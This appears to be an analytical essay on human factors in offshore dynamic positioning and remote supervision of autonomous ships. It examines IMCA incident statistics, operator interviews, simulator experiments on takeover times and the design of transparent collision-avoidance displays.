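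Just after 10:08, several large waves in a row pushed the vessel off position. The model had not predicted this, so all four measurements moved away from the predicted position together. When the difference exceeded 5 metres, the controller rejected all four references and relied on its own estimate. The manufacturer's software had a known weakness in these conditions.

The system raised an alarm for each reference within a couple of seconds, but the operator's screen showed only one line of alarms at a time. The operator accepted several alarms in quick succession without opening the full list, which included a warning that no reference was in use. The references still appeared to be online, so the operator waited for the thrusters to bring the vessel back while it moved further away.

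When the vessel picked up speed, the operator switched to the joystick and steered out of the 500-metre safety zone. IMCA considered this a valid choice. The operator could also have recalibrated the references, or waited 30 seconds for the system to do so.

The four references did not help because the controller checked them all against the same model. The operator was able to recover the vessel without knowing what was wrong because pulling away was safe whatever the cause. The captain of Big Orange XVIII also tried to pull away, but his commands could work only in manual mode. On the exposed side of the installation, the wait for the thrusters might have led to a collision.

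IMCA advises crews to keep the full alarm list open on the second operator station. That should help if somebody has time to read it, although a screen that kept the most serious alarm on top would take less effort to use. Process plants have a similar problem with alarm floods. Operators also dismiss alarms that they can see. IMCA's *DP Event Bulletin 01/22* (2022) describes a supply vessel whose crew cancelled alarms without assessing them during a 25-metre move alongside a pipelaying vessel. The supply vessel overshot by 7 metres. The two crews discussed this and tried another 25-metre move, and the vessel overshot by the same distance.

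### How IMCA counts causes

By 18 December 2025, IMCA had received 227 reports for the year, according to its *News in brief from the DP Committee* (2025). They included 67 incidents, 119 undesired events and 40 observations, which add up to 226 rather than 227. IMCA's *DP Station Keeping Report Form* (2025) defines an incident as a loss of DP capability and an undesired event as a loss of redundancy or a compromised capability. An observation is anything less serious that is still worth sharing.

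Each report can have a main cause and a secondary cause. The percentages below are shares of all 227 reports.

| Cause | Main | Secondary |
|---|---|---|
| Thrusters and propulsion | 60 (26%) | 8 (4%) |
| Power | 44 (19%) | 14 (6%) |
| Computer | 33 (15%) | 23 (10%) |
| Position references | 30 (13%) | 5 (2%) |
| Electrical | 16 (7%) | 45 (20%) |
| Human | 12 (5%) | 35 (15%) |
| Sensors | 9 (4%) | 7 (3%) |
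| Environmental | 8 (4%) | 13 (6%) |
| External factors | 6 (3%) | 12 (5%) |
| Mechanical | 4 (2%) | 28 (12%) |
| Unaccounted for | 5 (2%) | 37 (16%) |

IMCA does not explain the unaccounted-for reports. Leaving them out raises the human share of secondary causes from 15 to 18 per cent, the same figure IMCA's *Event analysis reveals common causes of DP failure* (2024) gives for 2023. Some reports may list a human cause in both columns, so people appear as a cause in between 35 and 47 of the 227 reports, or 15 to 21 per cent.

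These shares depend heavily on IMCA's coding rule. IMCA records the direct cause of an event as the main cause and the root cause as the secondary cause, which it has called the underlying cause since it revised the form. IMCA's *DP station keeping reporting scheme* (2026) gives the example of a thruster that stops because of a faulty power module, where the main cause is propulsion and the underlying cause is electrical. If an engineer had damaged the module during maintenance, the main cause would still be propulsion. A human mistake usually has to affect some piece of equipment before the vessel moves, so "human" will seldom be recorded as the main cause.

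The secondary cause has a different problem, because the form has space for one underlying cause and whoever fills it in has to decide how far back to look. In the blackout near the production vessel, for example, water had entered the fuel through a corroded vent pipe that ran through a full ballast tank. The crew had connected the fuel overflow tank to both sides of the fuel system at once, so the water reached all the engines. The purifiers did not raise an alarm because their controller still had its factory settings, with water monitoring switched off. IMCA asks its readers whether this was a mechanical or a human failure, but doesn't answer.

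Finer breakdowns are even less reliable. Riviera's *Data on DP incidents suggests industry becoming less safe*, a trade press report on IMCA's 2021 figures, divides human errors into decisions (43 per cent), actions (36 per cent), sensory errors (14 per cent) and memory (7 per cent). Fourteen errors split 6, 5, 2 and 1 would give the same percentages, so the breakdown may rest on only 14 errors.

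### A notepad on the console

In 2016 a vessel off Australia drifted more than 40 metres while divers were working on the seabed nearby. Two presses of the surge button had switched off automatic positioning, probably when someone put a notepad down on the side of the dynamic positioning console. Nobody was hurt. *Error tolerance in dynamic positioning systems* (2018), from the Australian offshore safety regulator NOPSEMA, recounts the event and what followed. NOPSEMA had issued an alert warning that requiring a double press may not be enough to prevent accidental activation.

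The company running the vessel had rated such an event unlikely, reasoning that it would take a rare combination of factors. NOPSEMA then searched IMCA's records for 2000–2016 and found 14 more losses of position after accidental changes of DP mode, five of which began with a clipboard or notebook on the console.

The search was a good use of an incident database because it showed that an apparent freak accident at one company had happened several times before. But it cannot support NOPSEMA's further conclusion that such events are significantly more frequent when viewed internationally. There are more DP vessels worldwide than in Australia, so there will be more accidental button presses worldwide even if each vessel runs the same risk.

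NOPSEMA then surveyed companies about 28 vessels and rigs, 96 per cent of which relied on double-press buttons. Most also had other protection, such as a cover over the buttons or an alarm when the mode changes. One measure was a small table on the operator's chair, so that nobody would need to put things on the console. Respondents noted that an inexperienced operator could easily miss the visual sign of a mode change. The British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), had found a worse problem in the incident behind its *Some Ergonomic Issues of DP Vessel Controls*, where the DP desk gave no clear indication that DP was off.

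Accidental presses still happen. In a case that IMCA published in May 2026 under the title *Think twice. Press once!*, a crew member testing the reset buttons of a bridge alarm pressed the emergency manual button on the port bridge wing by mistake. All the thrusters dropped out of DP while the vessel was drilling. It drifted 94.5 metres and equipment was damaged before the crew restored DP control.

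IMCA attributed the event to "lack of operational knowledge", and the crew were given more training. They also fitted a clear cover over the panel, a measure that manufacturers had recommended to NOPSEMA by 2018. The cover suggests that poor design explains the event at least as well, because a routine test should not bring anyone's finger close to an unprotected button that disconnects every thruster.

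### What operators remember

The reports contain little about how operators decide what to do. For her master's thesis, *Characteristics of Critical Incidents in Dynamic Positioning*, Martinsen (2013) interviewed 13 experienced DP operators about 24 incidents they had been involved in. She asked what they had noticed, what they had expected and what options they had considered.

In 19 of these 24 incidents, the operator had not expected the problem, and also in 19, there was not enough time to think. In 17, the operator saw only one option. Operators generally matched the situation to something they had experienced before and did what had worked then. Earlier research that Martinsen cites found that experienced fire commanders made decisions the same way.

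In 7 incidents the DP system was out of action and the operator had to take over. In the other 17 the operator chose to intervene, taking full manual control in 8 and changing the mode but still using the DP system in 9. The thesis gives two conflicting counts of the incidents in which operators identified the initiating fault before deciding what to do, 14 in one place and 10 in another. On either count, many operators acted without knowing the cause, like the one who missed the reference alarms.

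Procedures helped, since operators followed them in 18 incidents, including all 5 in which they did not recognise the situation. Operators also rehearsed failures mentally during quiet watches. One operator's captain had drilled him to ask what he would do if he lost a reference system or the vessel did not stop when it should. He had spent three years of watches thinking through which key he would press, and said this had been useful many times. Mental rehearsal needs few resources and partly addresses Bainbridge's worry about lack of practice, although it can only prepare people for failures they can imagine.

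Martinsen reports that the operator's intervention was important to recovery in all 24 incidents. This does not show that operators always succeed, because she recruited experienced people and asked them to choose their own incidents. Someone who had caused a serious collision might choose a different incident or decline the interview. Participants may also remember the sequence of noticing, understanding and acting as more orderly than it was.

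### The 80 per cent claim

Human error is widely said to cause about 80 per cent of marine accidents. Martinsen gives 80–90 per cent for accidents in general and calls such claims fashionable. In a 2021 paper, Krzysztof Wróbel looked for the origin of the maritime figure, which he calls a myth in the title.

Human causes are much less common in IMCA's records. Even if every unaccounted-for cause in the 2025 count were human, people would be a cause in at most 89 of the 227 reports, or 39 per cent. Sanchez-Varela and colleagues looked only at incidents during drilling from 2011 to 2015 and found a human cause in 9 of 42, or 21 per cent.

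This doesn't refute the claim, because most DP reports are not accidents and DP vessels are not typical ships. People may well play a larger part in the worst events. In IMCA's 2020 data, events with human, environmental or position-reference causes had a high ratio of actual incidents to milder events, according to Riviera's *Are barriers effective for 'loss of automatic DP control'?*

The larger difficulty is that the share of accidents attributed to human error depends on what one counts. In the blackout caused by water in the fuel, the direct cause was loss of power, so a count of direct causes would record no human error. But people routed the vent pipe through a ballast tank, approved the drawing, and left the purifiers on their factory settings. Anyone who counts every human contribution will find one in almost every accident, since people design and maintain all the equipment. An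 80 per cent figure therefore means very little without the rule used to classify causes.

Even if the figure is right, it doesn't imply that automation would prevent most accidents, though people sometimes use it to argue this. Automation also creates opportunities for new errors, such as the mode errors described above, and it may remove the person who would have recovered from a technical fault.

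### What the records leave out

IMCA cannot calculate how often DP fails per hour of use, because its report form has no field for the hours a vessel spends on DP. It does have such a rate for injuries. IMCA (2026) collected injury figures covering 1.02 billion working hours, and divides the number of injuries by the hours. The equivalent for DP would be

loss-of-position rate = losses of position ÷ hours on DP.

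Without the hours vessels spent on dynamic positioning (DP), nobody can tell whether the rise from 177 reports in 2023 to 227 in 2025 reflects more failures, more DP work or more willingness to report.

Missing hours can also mislead more elaborate analyses. Sanchez-Varela and colleagues fitted a model to their 42 drilling incidents that predicts whether an incident had a human cause from the percentage of thrusters online:

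P = 1 / (1 + e^−Z), where Z = 7.053 − 0.094 × percentage of thrusters online.

P, the probability that an incident had a human cause, is 91 per cent with half the thrusters online and 9 per cent with all of them online. The paper suggests keeping at least half the thrusters online to reduce the risk from human error. But P applies only once an incident has happened, so it does not give the probability of having one. Running more thrusters gives a vessel more that can fail, which would lower the human share of incidents even if operators made just as many mistakes. The model is also less impressive than its 88 per cent accuracy suggests, because answering "not human" every time would be right in 33 of the 42 cases, or 79 per cent.

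IMCA tries to track safety over time by the percentage of reports that are incidents. This was 31 per cent in 2021 and about 30 per cent in the 2025 count. The 2021 figure prompted Riviera's headline about an industry becoming less safe. If owners had reported another 100 minor observations in 2025, the percentage would have dropped to about 20 with the same number of incidents.

Unreported events are a serious gap in IMCA's database. IMCA's technical adviser, Richard Purser, said of the 2023 figures that only a small percentage of owners and operators were proactive and that IMCA knew of many events that went unreported. The record 217 reports for 2024 came from 56 companies, according to IMCA's *News in Brief from the DP Committee* (January 2025). The companies that report may be the careful ones, in which case the database underrepresents the worst practice. Reporting habits can greatly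 affect incident counts. According to the Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA), passenger vessels made up 9 per cent of the domestic commercial fleet in 2025 but 46 per cent of its reported incidents, more than eight times as many reports per vessel as the rest of the fleet. AMSA credits this to a good reporting culture.

Successful recoveries are even harder to count. IMCA's form has fields for what first alerted the crew, how far the vessel moved and how many minutes it took to regain control. These would help judge whether operators can respond in time, but the running counts do not include them. The quickest recoveries may never be recorded at all. If the operator in the wind farm had deselected the laser when the crane blocked it, the vessel would have stayed in position and there would have been little to report.

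## Simulator experiments on taking control of a ship from a distance

Incident records omit many cases in which operators recover quickly. In a simulator, researchers can stage the same near-collision for every participant, choose how long each has to respond, and count successes as well as failures. But the simulated watches are short, participants expect something to happen, and their mistakes have no real consequences.

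### Gamers and navigators on watch

In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) asked 32 people to supervise simulated autonomous ferries from a control room and to step in when necessary. Some were experienced navigators and the others video game players. Each participant faced two critical events, first a handover and then a takeover.

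The researchers varied five conditions, with two settings for each.

| Condition | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Gamers or navigators | Both groups had useful skills, and neither did better overall |
| Monitoring before the event | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, with minor effects on performance |
| Number of vessels | One or three | Worse performance with three |
| Time available to respond | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse performance with 20 seconds |
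| Decision support system | Available or not | Worse performance without it |

This is a factorial design, which means that the researchers varied all the conditions at once. Five conditions with two settings each give 32 combinations, so there was about one person per combination. The researchers can still study each condition separately, for example by comparing everyone who had one vessel with everyone who had three, because the other conditions roughly even out between the two groups. But an even split leaves only 16 people in each group.

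With groups that small, researchers have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, with the average member of the better group outscoring about 84 per cent of the other group. A moderate difference between gamers and navigators could easily have gone unnoticed. Finding no difference therefore doesn't show that the two groups are equally good, and it is weak evidence against requiring remote operators to have worked at sea. Effects detected in small experiments also tend to be overestimated, so the harm from supervising three vessels may be smaller than it looked here.

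Effects that depend on a combination of conditions are even less certain. In a preprint under the same title, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023) reported that gamers had an advantage when the number of vessels and decision support were taken into account, and that monitoring time mattered in combination with time pressure. Neither combination appears in the published abstract. Five conditions form ten pairs, and testing all ten at the usual 5 per cent threshold gives about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false positive. Veitch (2023) released the raw data on performance and reaction times as an open dataset, so others can check these effects.

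All participants did the handover before the takeover. They had therefore just dealt with one emergency when the takeover began and had good reason to expect another, so they were probably more alert than an operator would be on a quiet night. The fixed order also makes the two tasks hard to compare, since any difference between them could come from practice or tiredness.

The watches were also short, and the longer one ended at about the point where people's attention failed in Mackworth's vigilance experiments. The minor effect of monitoring time may therefore be weak evidence of how well operators would perform in the sixth hour of a shift.

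Real operators may also have reasons to hesitate that participants in a simulator don't. The Norwegian Public Roads Administration plans to use automated ferries monitored from shore on the Lavik–Oppedal route from autumn 2026. *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations* (Aarset, 2026) reports that two researchers, including Veitch's co-author Ole Andreas Alsos, have asked whether penalties for taking control could influence operators' decisions. If operators are penalised for unnecessary takeovers, they have more reason to wait a little longer to be sure, though they may have only 20 seconds to take control.

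### The MUNIN trials

The European project MUNIN had tried out remote supervision about a decade earlier. In *From desk to field*, Man, Lundh and colleagues (2015) put four master mariners and a ship's engineer through five scenarios over two days in a prototype control centre. The master mariners took turns as operator and captain. The operator watched six simulated cargo ships on six dashboards, each with nine panels that showed a green, yellow or red flag. Yellow meant that attention was needed, and red meant that immediate action was needed. If the operator needed help, a supervisor would call in the captain or the engineer.

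Some alarms failed to appear. One operator missed an alarm that did appear because he was busy with several tasks and had focused on one part of the display. A participant said, "If there is no audio with the alarm, we probably would miss it". Other alarms came late because the designers had set the thresholds badly, which left the team too little time to react. Participants also had difficulty checking what the screens showed. They could not feel the waves or hear the engines, and they asked for cameras and sound from the ship.

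In the collision scenario, another ship broke the collision regulations and the operator got a red flag. He thought he could handle it himself and later admitted, "I called the captain late". There was no rule for when to call. The captain was supposed to make the final decision, but he arrived knowing nothing about the situation and had to catch up by talking to the operator and looking at shared displays. Man and colleagues call the captain the most vulnerable link in the team's situation awareness.

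These trials do not show that six ships are too many, because nobody tried the same scenarios with one or two ships, the software was unfinished and had faults, and the participants had only about two hours of instruction and practice. The late call to the captain could have happened with a single ship, and it is better evidence about the chain of command, which brought in the most experienced person last. Letting the operator act alone, or sending the first alert to the captain and the operator at the same time, would avoid some of the delay.

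### How many ships per operator

MUNIN proposed the figure of six ships without properly testing it. Arholm (2019), in *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, notes that the project's final report does not explain where the figure came from and marks the results as inconclusive. Under the proposal, an operator would monitor each ship actively for five minutes and then all six passively for 30 minutes, so each ship would get five minutes of undivided attention in about an hour.

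For his master's thesis, Arholm ran a simulator experiment at MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute. He divided 13 men with some navigation experience into groups that supervised one, three or six vessels. The groups with three and six reported lower situation awareness and higher workload than the group with one. Each group had only four or five people, and people's ratings of their own awareness are an imperfect guide to what they missed. Arholm attributed these results to the first version of MARIN's interface, which he thought a redesign could improve.

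Both experiments that compared different numbers of vessels found problems with three. This doesn't show that supervising three vessels is unsafe, because performance can be worse than with one vessel and still be good enough, particularly if operators have decision support and plenty of time. But whoever wants to reduce the number of operators should have to show that it is safe, and so far they have not. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, knew of no published demonstration that one operator could robustly supervise several vessels with acceptable performance in realistic conditions. They add that most remote operation centres currently assign one operator to one vessel. A 2026 trial of automatic navigation and docking, discussed below, did not test supervision of several vessels either.

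Veitch and colleagues observed 64 interventions, two for each participant. To be reasonably confident that operators fail less than once in 100 interventions, researchers would need to observe about 300 interventions without a failure, under conditions close to real work.

They would also need to test what happens when two ships need help at once. In Veitch's experiment, the two events came one after the other. Suppose that each ship needs help once every ten hours on average and keeps the operator busy for ten minutes each time. When a ship needs help, the chance that the operator is already busy with another is about 3 per cent with three ships and 8 per cent with six. The assumed rates are invented, and the resulting chances are probably too low because they assume that ships run into trouble independently. Ships in the same fog bank may well need help at the same time, and a satellite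 outage or a software fault could affect the whole fleet.

### Five minutes to a collision

How much attention each ship needs depends on how quickly somebody must respond. Suppose two ships are approaching head-on at 12 knots each, and the automation first flags the danger when they are 2 nautical miles apart. They are closing at 24 knots, or 0.4 nautical miles a minute, so they will meet in five minutes.

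The operator does not have all of that time, because the ship has to turn early enough to pass at a safe distance. The collision regulations require both ships in this situation to turn to starboard, but suppose that the other ship does nothing. At equal speeds, the distance at which they pass is

passing distance = R × sin(θ/2),

where R is the distance between the ships when the operator's ship has finished turning and θ is the angle of the turn. A 60-degree turn gives a passing distance of half of R. To pass half a mile off, the ship must therefore be on its new course when the other ship is still 1 mile away, which is halfway through the five minutes. If the ship takes a minute to turn, the operator has 90 seconds to notice the alert, understand the situation, choose a turn and order it.

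In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues report a survey of 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. A master in this situation resembles an operator who has not been watching, since the ship has been running without him and he has to find out quickly what is wrong. The masters estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes in emergencies and 6.1 minutes in routine situations to reach the bridge and understand enough to make decisions.

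These times include the walk to the bridge, so an operator already at the console should be faster. Christensen and colleagues cite an experiment with automated inland vessels which suggested that takeovers would take more than 20 seconds even in simplified situations. In the table below, I assume 30 seconds for an operator watching this ship and 90 seconds for one busy with another. The third case uses the masters' average. I assume throughout that decisions take 20 seconds.

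| | Watching this ship | Busy with another ship | Called from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and understand | 30 s | 90 s | 174 s |
| Decide and order the turn | 20 s | 20 s | 20 s |
| Ship turns 60 degrees | 60 s | 60 s | 60 s |
| Total | 1 min 50 s | 2 min 50 s | 4 min 14 s |
| Distance apart after the turn | 1.27 miles | 0.87 miles | 0.31 miles |
| Passing distance | 0.63 miles | 0.43 miles | 0.15 miles |

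If the operator is already watching the ship, there is time to spare. If the operator is busy elsewhere, the ship passes slightly less than half a mile from the other ship. If the operator has to come from elsewhere, the distance is about 280 metres, which is very close for two large ships. Nine of the 47 masters said they needed five minutes in an emergency, by which time the ships would already have met.

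The masters recalled taking about as long to respond to their most stressful emergency call (3.1 minutes) as to their most recent one (3.2 minutes), although they had less time available in the stressful cases (8.1 minutes on average, against 10.3). Wróbel and colleagues suggest that masters hurry to every call and find out how urgent it is only when they arrive. Experience made practically no difference to the times they gave. It would therefore be unwise to assume that a remote operator will respond faster in a crisis, or that hiring experienced operators will shorten the response.

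People reported these times from memory, and the researchers do not consider their small sample representative. A master on a ship also has an advantage over a remote operator, because the officer who called him can explain the problem and keep steering in the meantime.

Raising the alarm earlier would help more than any likely improvement in the operator's speed. If the automation flagged the other ship at 4 miles, even an operator called from elsewhere could pass more than a mile from it. But many encounters at 4 miles resolve without intervention, so operators would get more unnecessary alarms and might start to ignore them.

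### Handover displays and staged alarms

Helping the operator understand the situation faster can also save time. In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe (2023) develops his idea of a countdown display. In his example, an orange border means that this is a warning and no manual action is necessary yet. An icon shows the other ship as it would look from the bridge. The display also shows the weather and the collision rule that applies.

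Porathe's main example of what can go wrong without such a display is the cruise ship Viking Sky, which nearly ran aground off Norway in March 2019 with 1,373 people on board. That morning, the engine control room had received 18 alarms about low lubricating oil, each of which cleared within seconds. In the afternoon, in a storm close to land, the generators shut down automatically to prevent damage, and the ship lost all propulsion. It came within a ship's length of grounding before the crew restarted the engines. Porathe, writing before the investigators published their final report, thinks the automation should have offered the crew the option of delaying the shutdown, since sheltered water was only half an hour away.

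That option is risky because an engine short of oil may break down permanently. But the crew, unlike the automation, could have weighed this risk against that of hitting the rocks. The morning's alarms reported the oil level without making clear that the ship might lose its engines. A staged alarm would first report the low oil, then warn of a shutdown, show the time remaining, and let the crew postpone the shutdown.

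Porathe also proposes that each operator work at a set readiness level with a maximum response time, which the automation would use to decide when to sound the alarm. In the head-on example, an operator with a maximum response time of five minutes would need the alert when the ships were about 3.5 miles apart. The automation would also need a plan for when nobody responds, and Porathe insists that it must never hand the ship to an unprepared operator.

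The evidence for these proposals is indirect because Porathe's paper describes a concept and reports no test. Veitch's participants did better with a decision support system, which suggests that some on-screen help is useful but doesn't show that a countdown or an orange border is the right kind. In the MUNIN trials, some operators said they could tell that a situation would reach a red flag, so staged warnings may help people anticipate problems. But Man and colleagues thought that three colours were too crude and that alarms should show how a situation was developing.

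Wróbel's survey gives a reason to improve on today's alarms. In their most stressful calls, 27 of 37 masters found the officer's handover effective, but only 18 found the bridge alarms effective, and 11 said the alarms did not help at all. An officer can answer questions and mention things the designers of an alarm did not anticipate. A screen may replace some of this, depending partly on how well it explains its advice, and researchers have tested such explanations separately.

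A handover display also does not help in a takeover, because there is no alarm to open it. Arholm cites a 12-person experiment by Pazouki and colleagues in which all but one of the participants without special training missed an automation failure that came without an alarm.

### Manoeuvres that buy time

If the operator cannot respond in time, the automation can take a cautious action until they do. In the head-on example, it might start a 30-degree turn to starboard within ten seconds and complete it in another 40. The ships would then pass 0.43 miles apart, the same distance the busy operator achieved with a 60-degree turn two minutes later. The operator could still turn further after working out what was happening.

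Ordinary collision-avoidance software can make such a turn because the turn depends only on the other ship's position and motion. The software is less useful when the right action depends on what something means. For example, a flag that warns of divers may be on a small boat that is easy to avoid, but radar doesn't show the people in the water. Christensen and colleagues tested whether vision-language models could handle such cases. These AI models take in images and text together and can describe what is happening in a scene.

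In the Semantic Lookout system, a fast monitor raises an alert when the camera image differs from what the vessel normally encounters. Other software finds the open water in the image, draws short routes across it and discards any that are unsafe. The vision-language model then chooses one of the remaining routes or has the vessel hold its position. The vessel carries out this choice until the operator takes over with a joystick or the alert clears. The model cannot change the voyage plan, and it can send the vessel over rocks only if the earlier software has mistaken them for open water.

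The researchers tried the system on 40 harbour scenes. Models that answered in under ten seconds did almost as well at scene understanding as slower ones. The system's choices matched people's judgements more often than simple rules did, such as keeping course or turning to starboard, and in scenes with a fire it moved the vessel further away. In a field run on the water, the whole sequence worked, from the alert to the operator taking over.

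This is promising for a small harbour vessel, but 40 scenes are too few to show that it is safe. Even a perfect score would be compatible with a mistake in about one scene in 14. The system relied on a camera alone, so darkness or fog could be a serious problem. Ten seconds matters little at 5 knots, when a vessel covers about 26 metres, but the two ships in the head-on example would come more than 120 metres closer in that time. A large cargo ship also cannot simply stop and hold its position, so it would need different fallback manoeuvres.

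A fallback also needs reliable sensors, or at least a warning when they are unreliable. Kondratyev, Khekert and colleagues tested a system that compares its sensors with each other and reduces the automation's authority when its position estimate becomes unreliable (*Risk-Aware Fault-Tolerant Multisensor Fusion for Human–Machine Decision Support in Autonomous Navigation*, 2026). They made 40 runs through channels and into berths, and degraded the sensors in 16 of them. The system detected the faults in about three seconds on average. In one docking run with several faults at once, it aborted repeatedly, and the researchers recorded no case of unsafe automatic operation.

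Three seconds is fast enough to leave the operator most of the available time. But the researchers chose the faults and did not measure workload or trust, so the trial tested the automation's ability to request help more than the operator's ability to respond. Aborting is also riskier in a narrow channel with a strong current, where a stopped vessel may drift aground, than in calm water, where it can try docking again.

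An operator who takes over during a fallback has to understand both the original hazard and the manoeuvre the vessel has already begun. The controls can make this easier or harder. In Semantic Lookout, moving the joystick overrides the automation immediately, whereas moving the handles on Big Orange XVIII did not. Porathe's joystick requires the operator to press a button first. Neither paper compares the two joystick designs.

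## Experiments on what a decision support system should show

Software may track twenty ships and compare dozens of routes before it proposes a manoeuvre, and the navigator may have 90 seconds to approve or reject it. The designer has to show enough of this information for the navigator to tell a good plan from a bad one, but not so much that reading it takes up all the available time.

### One encounter, shown in several ways

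Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, drew three versions of a head-on encounter on a radar screen, with the navigator's own ship in the centre. Each version showed more information than the last.

The simplest version shows only what the ship is going to do. A line marks its track for the next 18 minutes, and the letters GW mean that it will give way. The text beside the radar picture gives the next action, a 12-degree turn to starboard. A navigator might wonder why the turn is so small, and the screen does not explain it. Under the collision regulations, changes of course should be easy for the other ship to see, and if both ships have the same speed, a 12-degree turn gives half a mile of clearance only if they are still almost 5 miles apart when the turn is complete.

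The next version also shows which ships the system treats as a risk. The oncoming ship is red because the system predicts that it will pass too close. A second ship is orange because the system took it into account when planning the turn, so it may be why the turn is small. Labels give the type of encounter and ship, and a marking around the navigator's own ship shows where it can manoeuvre in the next six minutes. The fullest version adds an identifier and a provisional classification for every ship the system has detected, and the status of the system's sensors.

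An experienced navigator can work out from these labels which collision rule applies. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) developed a display that can name the rule when it explains why the system rejected other manoeuvres. In a head-on encounter, the rule is Rule 14, which requires both ships to turn to starboard. The display draws the proposed manoeuvre next to the original course and one alternative, such as a turn to port or a lower speed. Text boxes give the main reason for choosing the proposal over each of these two options.

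The planner behind this display tries out many combinations of course and speed. It gives each manoeuvre a cost for collision risk, a cost for breaking the rules, a cost for leaving the planned course, and so on, and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total. To explain the choice, the software compares the costs item by item:

reason shown = the item with the largest value of (cost of alternative − cost of chosen manoeuvre).

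Here are some invented costs for the head-on encounter.

| Item | Starboard turn (chosen) | Port turn |
|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 20 | 25 |
| Breaking the collision rules | 0 | 40 |
| Leaving the planned course | 15 | 10 |
| Total | 35 | 75 |

The largest saving is 40, so the box shows the collision rule as the reason. It leaves out that a port turn would stay closer to the planned course, because the method selects only from items on which the chosen manoeuvre is better. Jose and colleagues show only one reason so as not to overload the navigator, which is sensible, but the navigator then sees no argument against the plan.

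Apart from the sensor status, none of these displays shows how uncertain the software's output is. Jose and colleagues assumed that the software had the exact positions of the other ships, so there was no uncertainty to show. Porathe's sketch had a certainty figure beside the route. A designer could also draw the oncoming ship's predicted track as a widening band, or label a ship "probably a trawler".

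### Where the layers came from

The three versions of the radar screen were based on a task analysis. For van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, researchers observed and interviewed 11 navigators. They identified the navigators' goals, then the decisions and tasks those goals involve, and then the information each task requires, as van de Merwe (2023) outlines in *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems*. For example, a navigator who wants to keep clear of another ship has to decide whether there is a risk of collision, and so needs to know how close the ships will pass and when. The researchers analysed ordinary navigation first and then the work of supervising an automatic system.

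The result was a long, unranked list of information, and showing all of it at once would probably overwhelm people. The researchers therefore sorted it into layers using a standard four-stage model of information processing: taking in information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The first layer shows the chosen action, because they thought a supervisor would first want to know whether the system could avoid the collision. The analysis behind the choice comes next, and the input data last. Two navigators then talked through five traffic situations with these layers, describing how they thought the system would solve each one, and the researchers used their comments to revise the displays.

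This order suits a navigator who expects the plan to be sound and wants to see it quickly. A navigator looking for mistakes might do better to start with the ships the system has detected, since a plan that overlooks a ship can still look reasonable.

### What 34 navigators understood

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) tested four levels of transparency with 34 navigators. The levels differed in how much the display showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. The researchers created 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity and asked the navigators to interpret what the system showed.

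| Measure | Effect of more transparency | Effect of more complex traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Better | Worse |
| Mental workload | No increase | Worse |
| Time to understand the system's decisions and plans | Longer when the display showed the reasoning | Longer |

The most encouraging result was that transparency cancelled out the effect of traffic complexity on understanding, the middle part of situation awareness, so navigators could follow the system's reasoning even in difficult traffic. On the other measures, results were worse in complex traffic whatever the display showed.

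Van de Merwe's thesis summarises the experiment as finding effects on situation awareness and task performance but not on mental workload. The effect on task performance was that navigators needed more time when they could see the reasoning. How much that matters depends on the time available. In the earlier example of two ships closing at 24 knots, where the operator orders a 60-degree turn, the ships pass about 90 metres closer for each extra 15 seconds the operator spends reading. An operator who is already watching the ship has time for this, but for the operator who was busy with another ship, the passing distance was already less than half a mile without the extra reading. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise developers to be careful with such displays where time is critical.

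In the groundwork for the experiment, "complex" meant that something, such as a buoy or another ship, blocked some of the possible manoeuvres. The researchers left out bad weather and technical failures, and the navigator's ship was never in direct conflict with more than one other ship at a time. The results may therefore not apply to encounters with several ships, where a plan is harder to read.

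Jose and colleagues did include such encounters. They showed four experienced officers two situations with one other ship and two with several, and asked them to accept or decline the proposed manoeuvre. The officers found the explanations highly valuable in the complex encounters, but the explanations could also increase their workload. This differs from the result with 34 navigators, perhaps because Jose's display has more text to read, although four people are too few to be sure. The researchers suggest showing explanations on demand or only in some situations. Showing them on demand saves time, but a navigator who sees nothing odd about a plan has little reason to ask for one.

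In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) showed nautical students and licensed navigators layers of labels, diagrams and simulations of what would happen next. The participants preferred the layers that helped them anticipate events, but the layers did not improve every part of situation awareness. The researchers also observed a tendency towards passive decision-making. If this means that navigators wait for the system's plan instead of forming their own, a better display could leave them less able to spot a bad plan.

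### Conflicting results on time, uncertainty and trust

Before the experiment, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments from safety-critical fields. About half were military, and none concerned ships. Twelve used people without expertise in the task, typically students or members of the public. The results generally favoured transparency, and only two studies found an increase in workload.

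In the experiments where people had to respond to a proposal, transparency made them faster in two, slower in one, and made no difference in one. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five earlier studies and concluded that transparency did not seem to affect response time. A display probably saves time when it brings together information that people would otherwise have to look for, and slows people down when it adds something to read. The 34 navigators could see what the ship was going to do without being shown its reasoning, so the reasoning gave them more to read.

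Findings on situation awareness may conflict partly because researchers measure it in different ways. In one experiment in the 2022 review, transparency improved people's answers to questions about the situation but not their ratings of their own awareness. The reviewers suggest that such ratings may partly reflect confidence.

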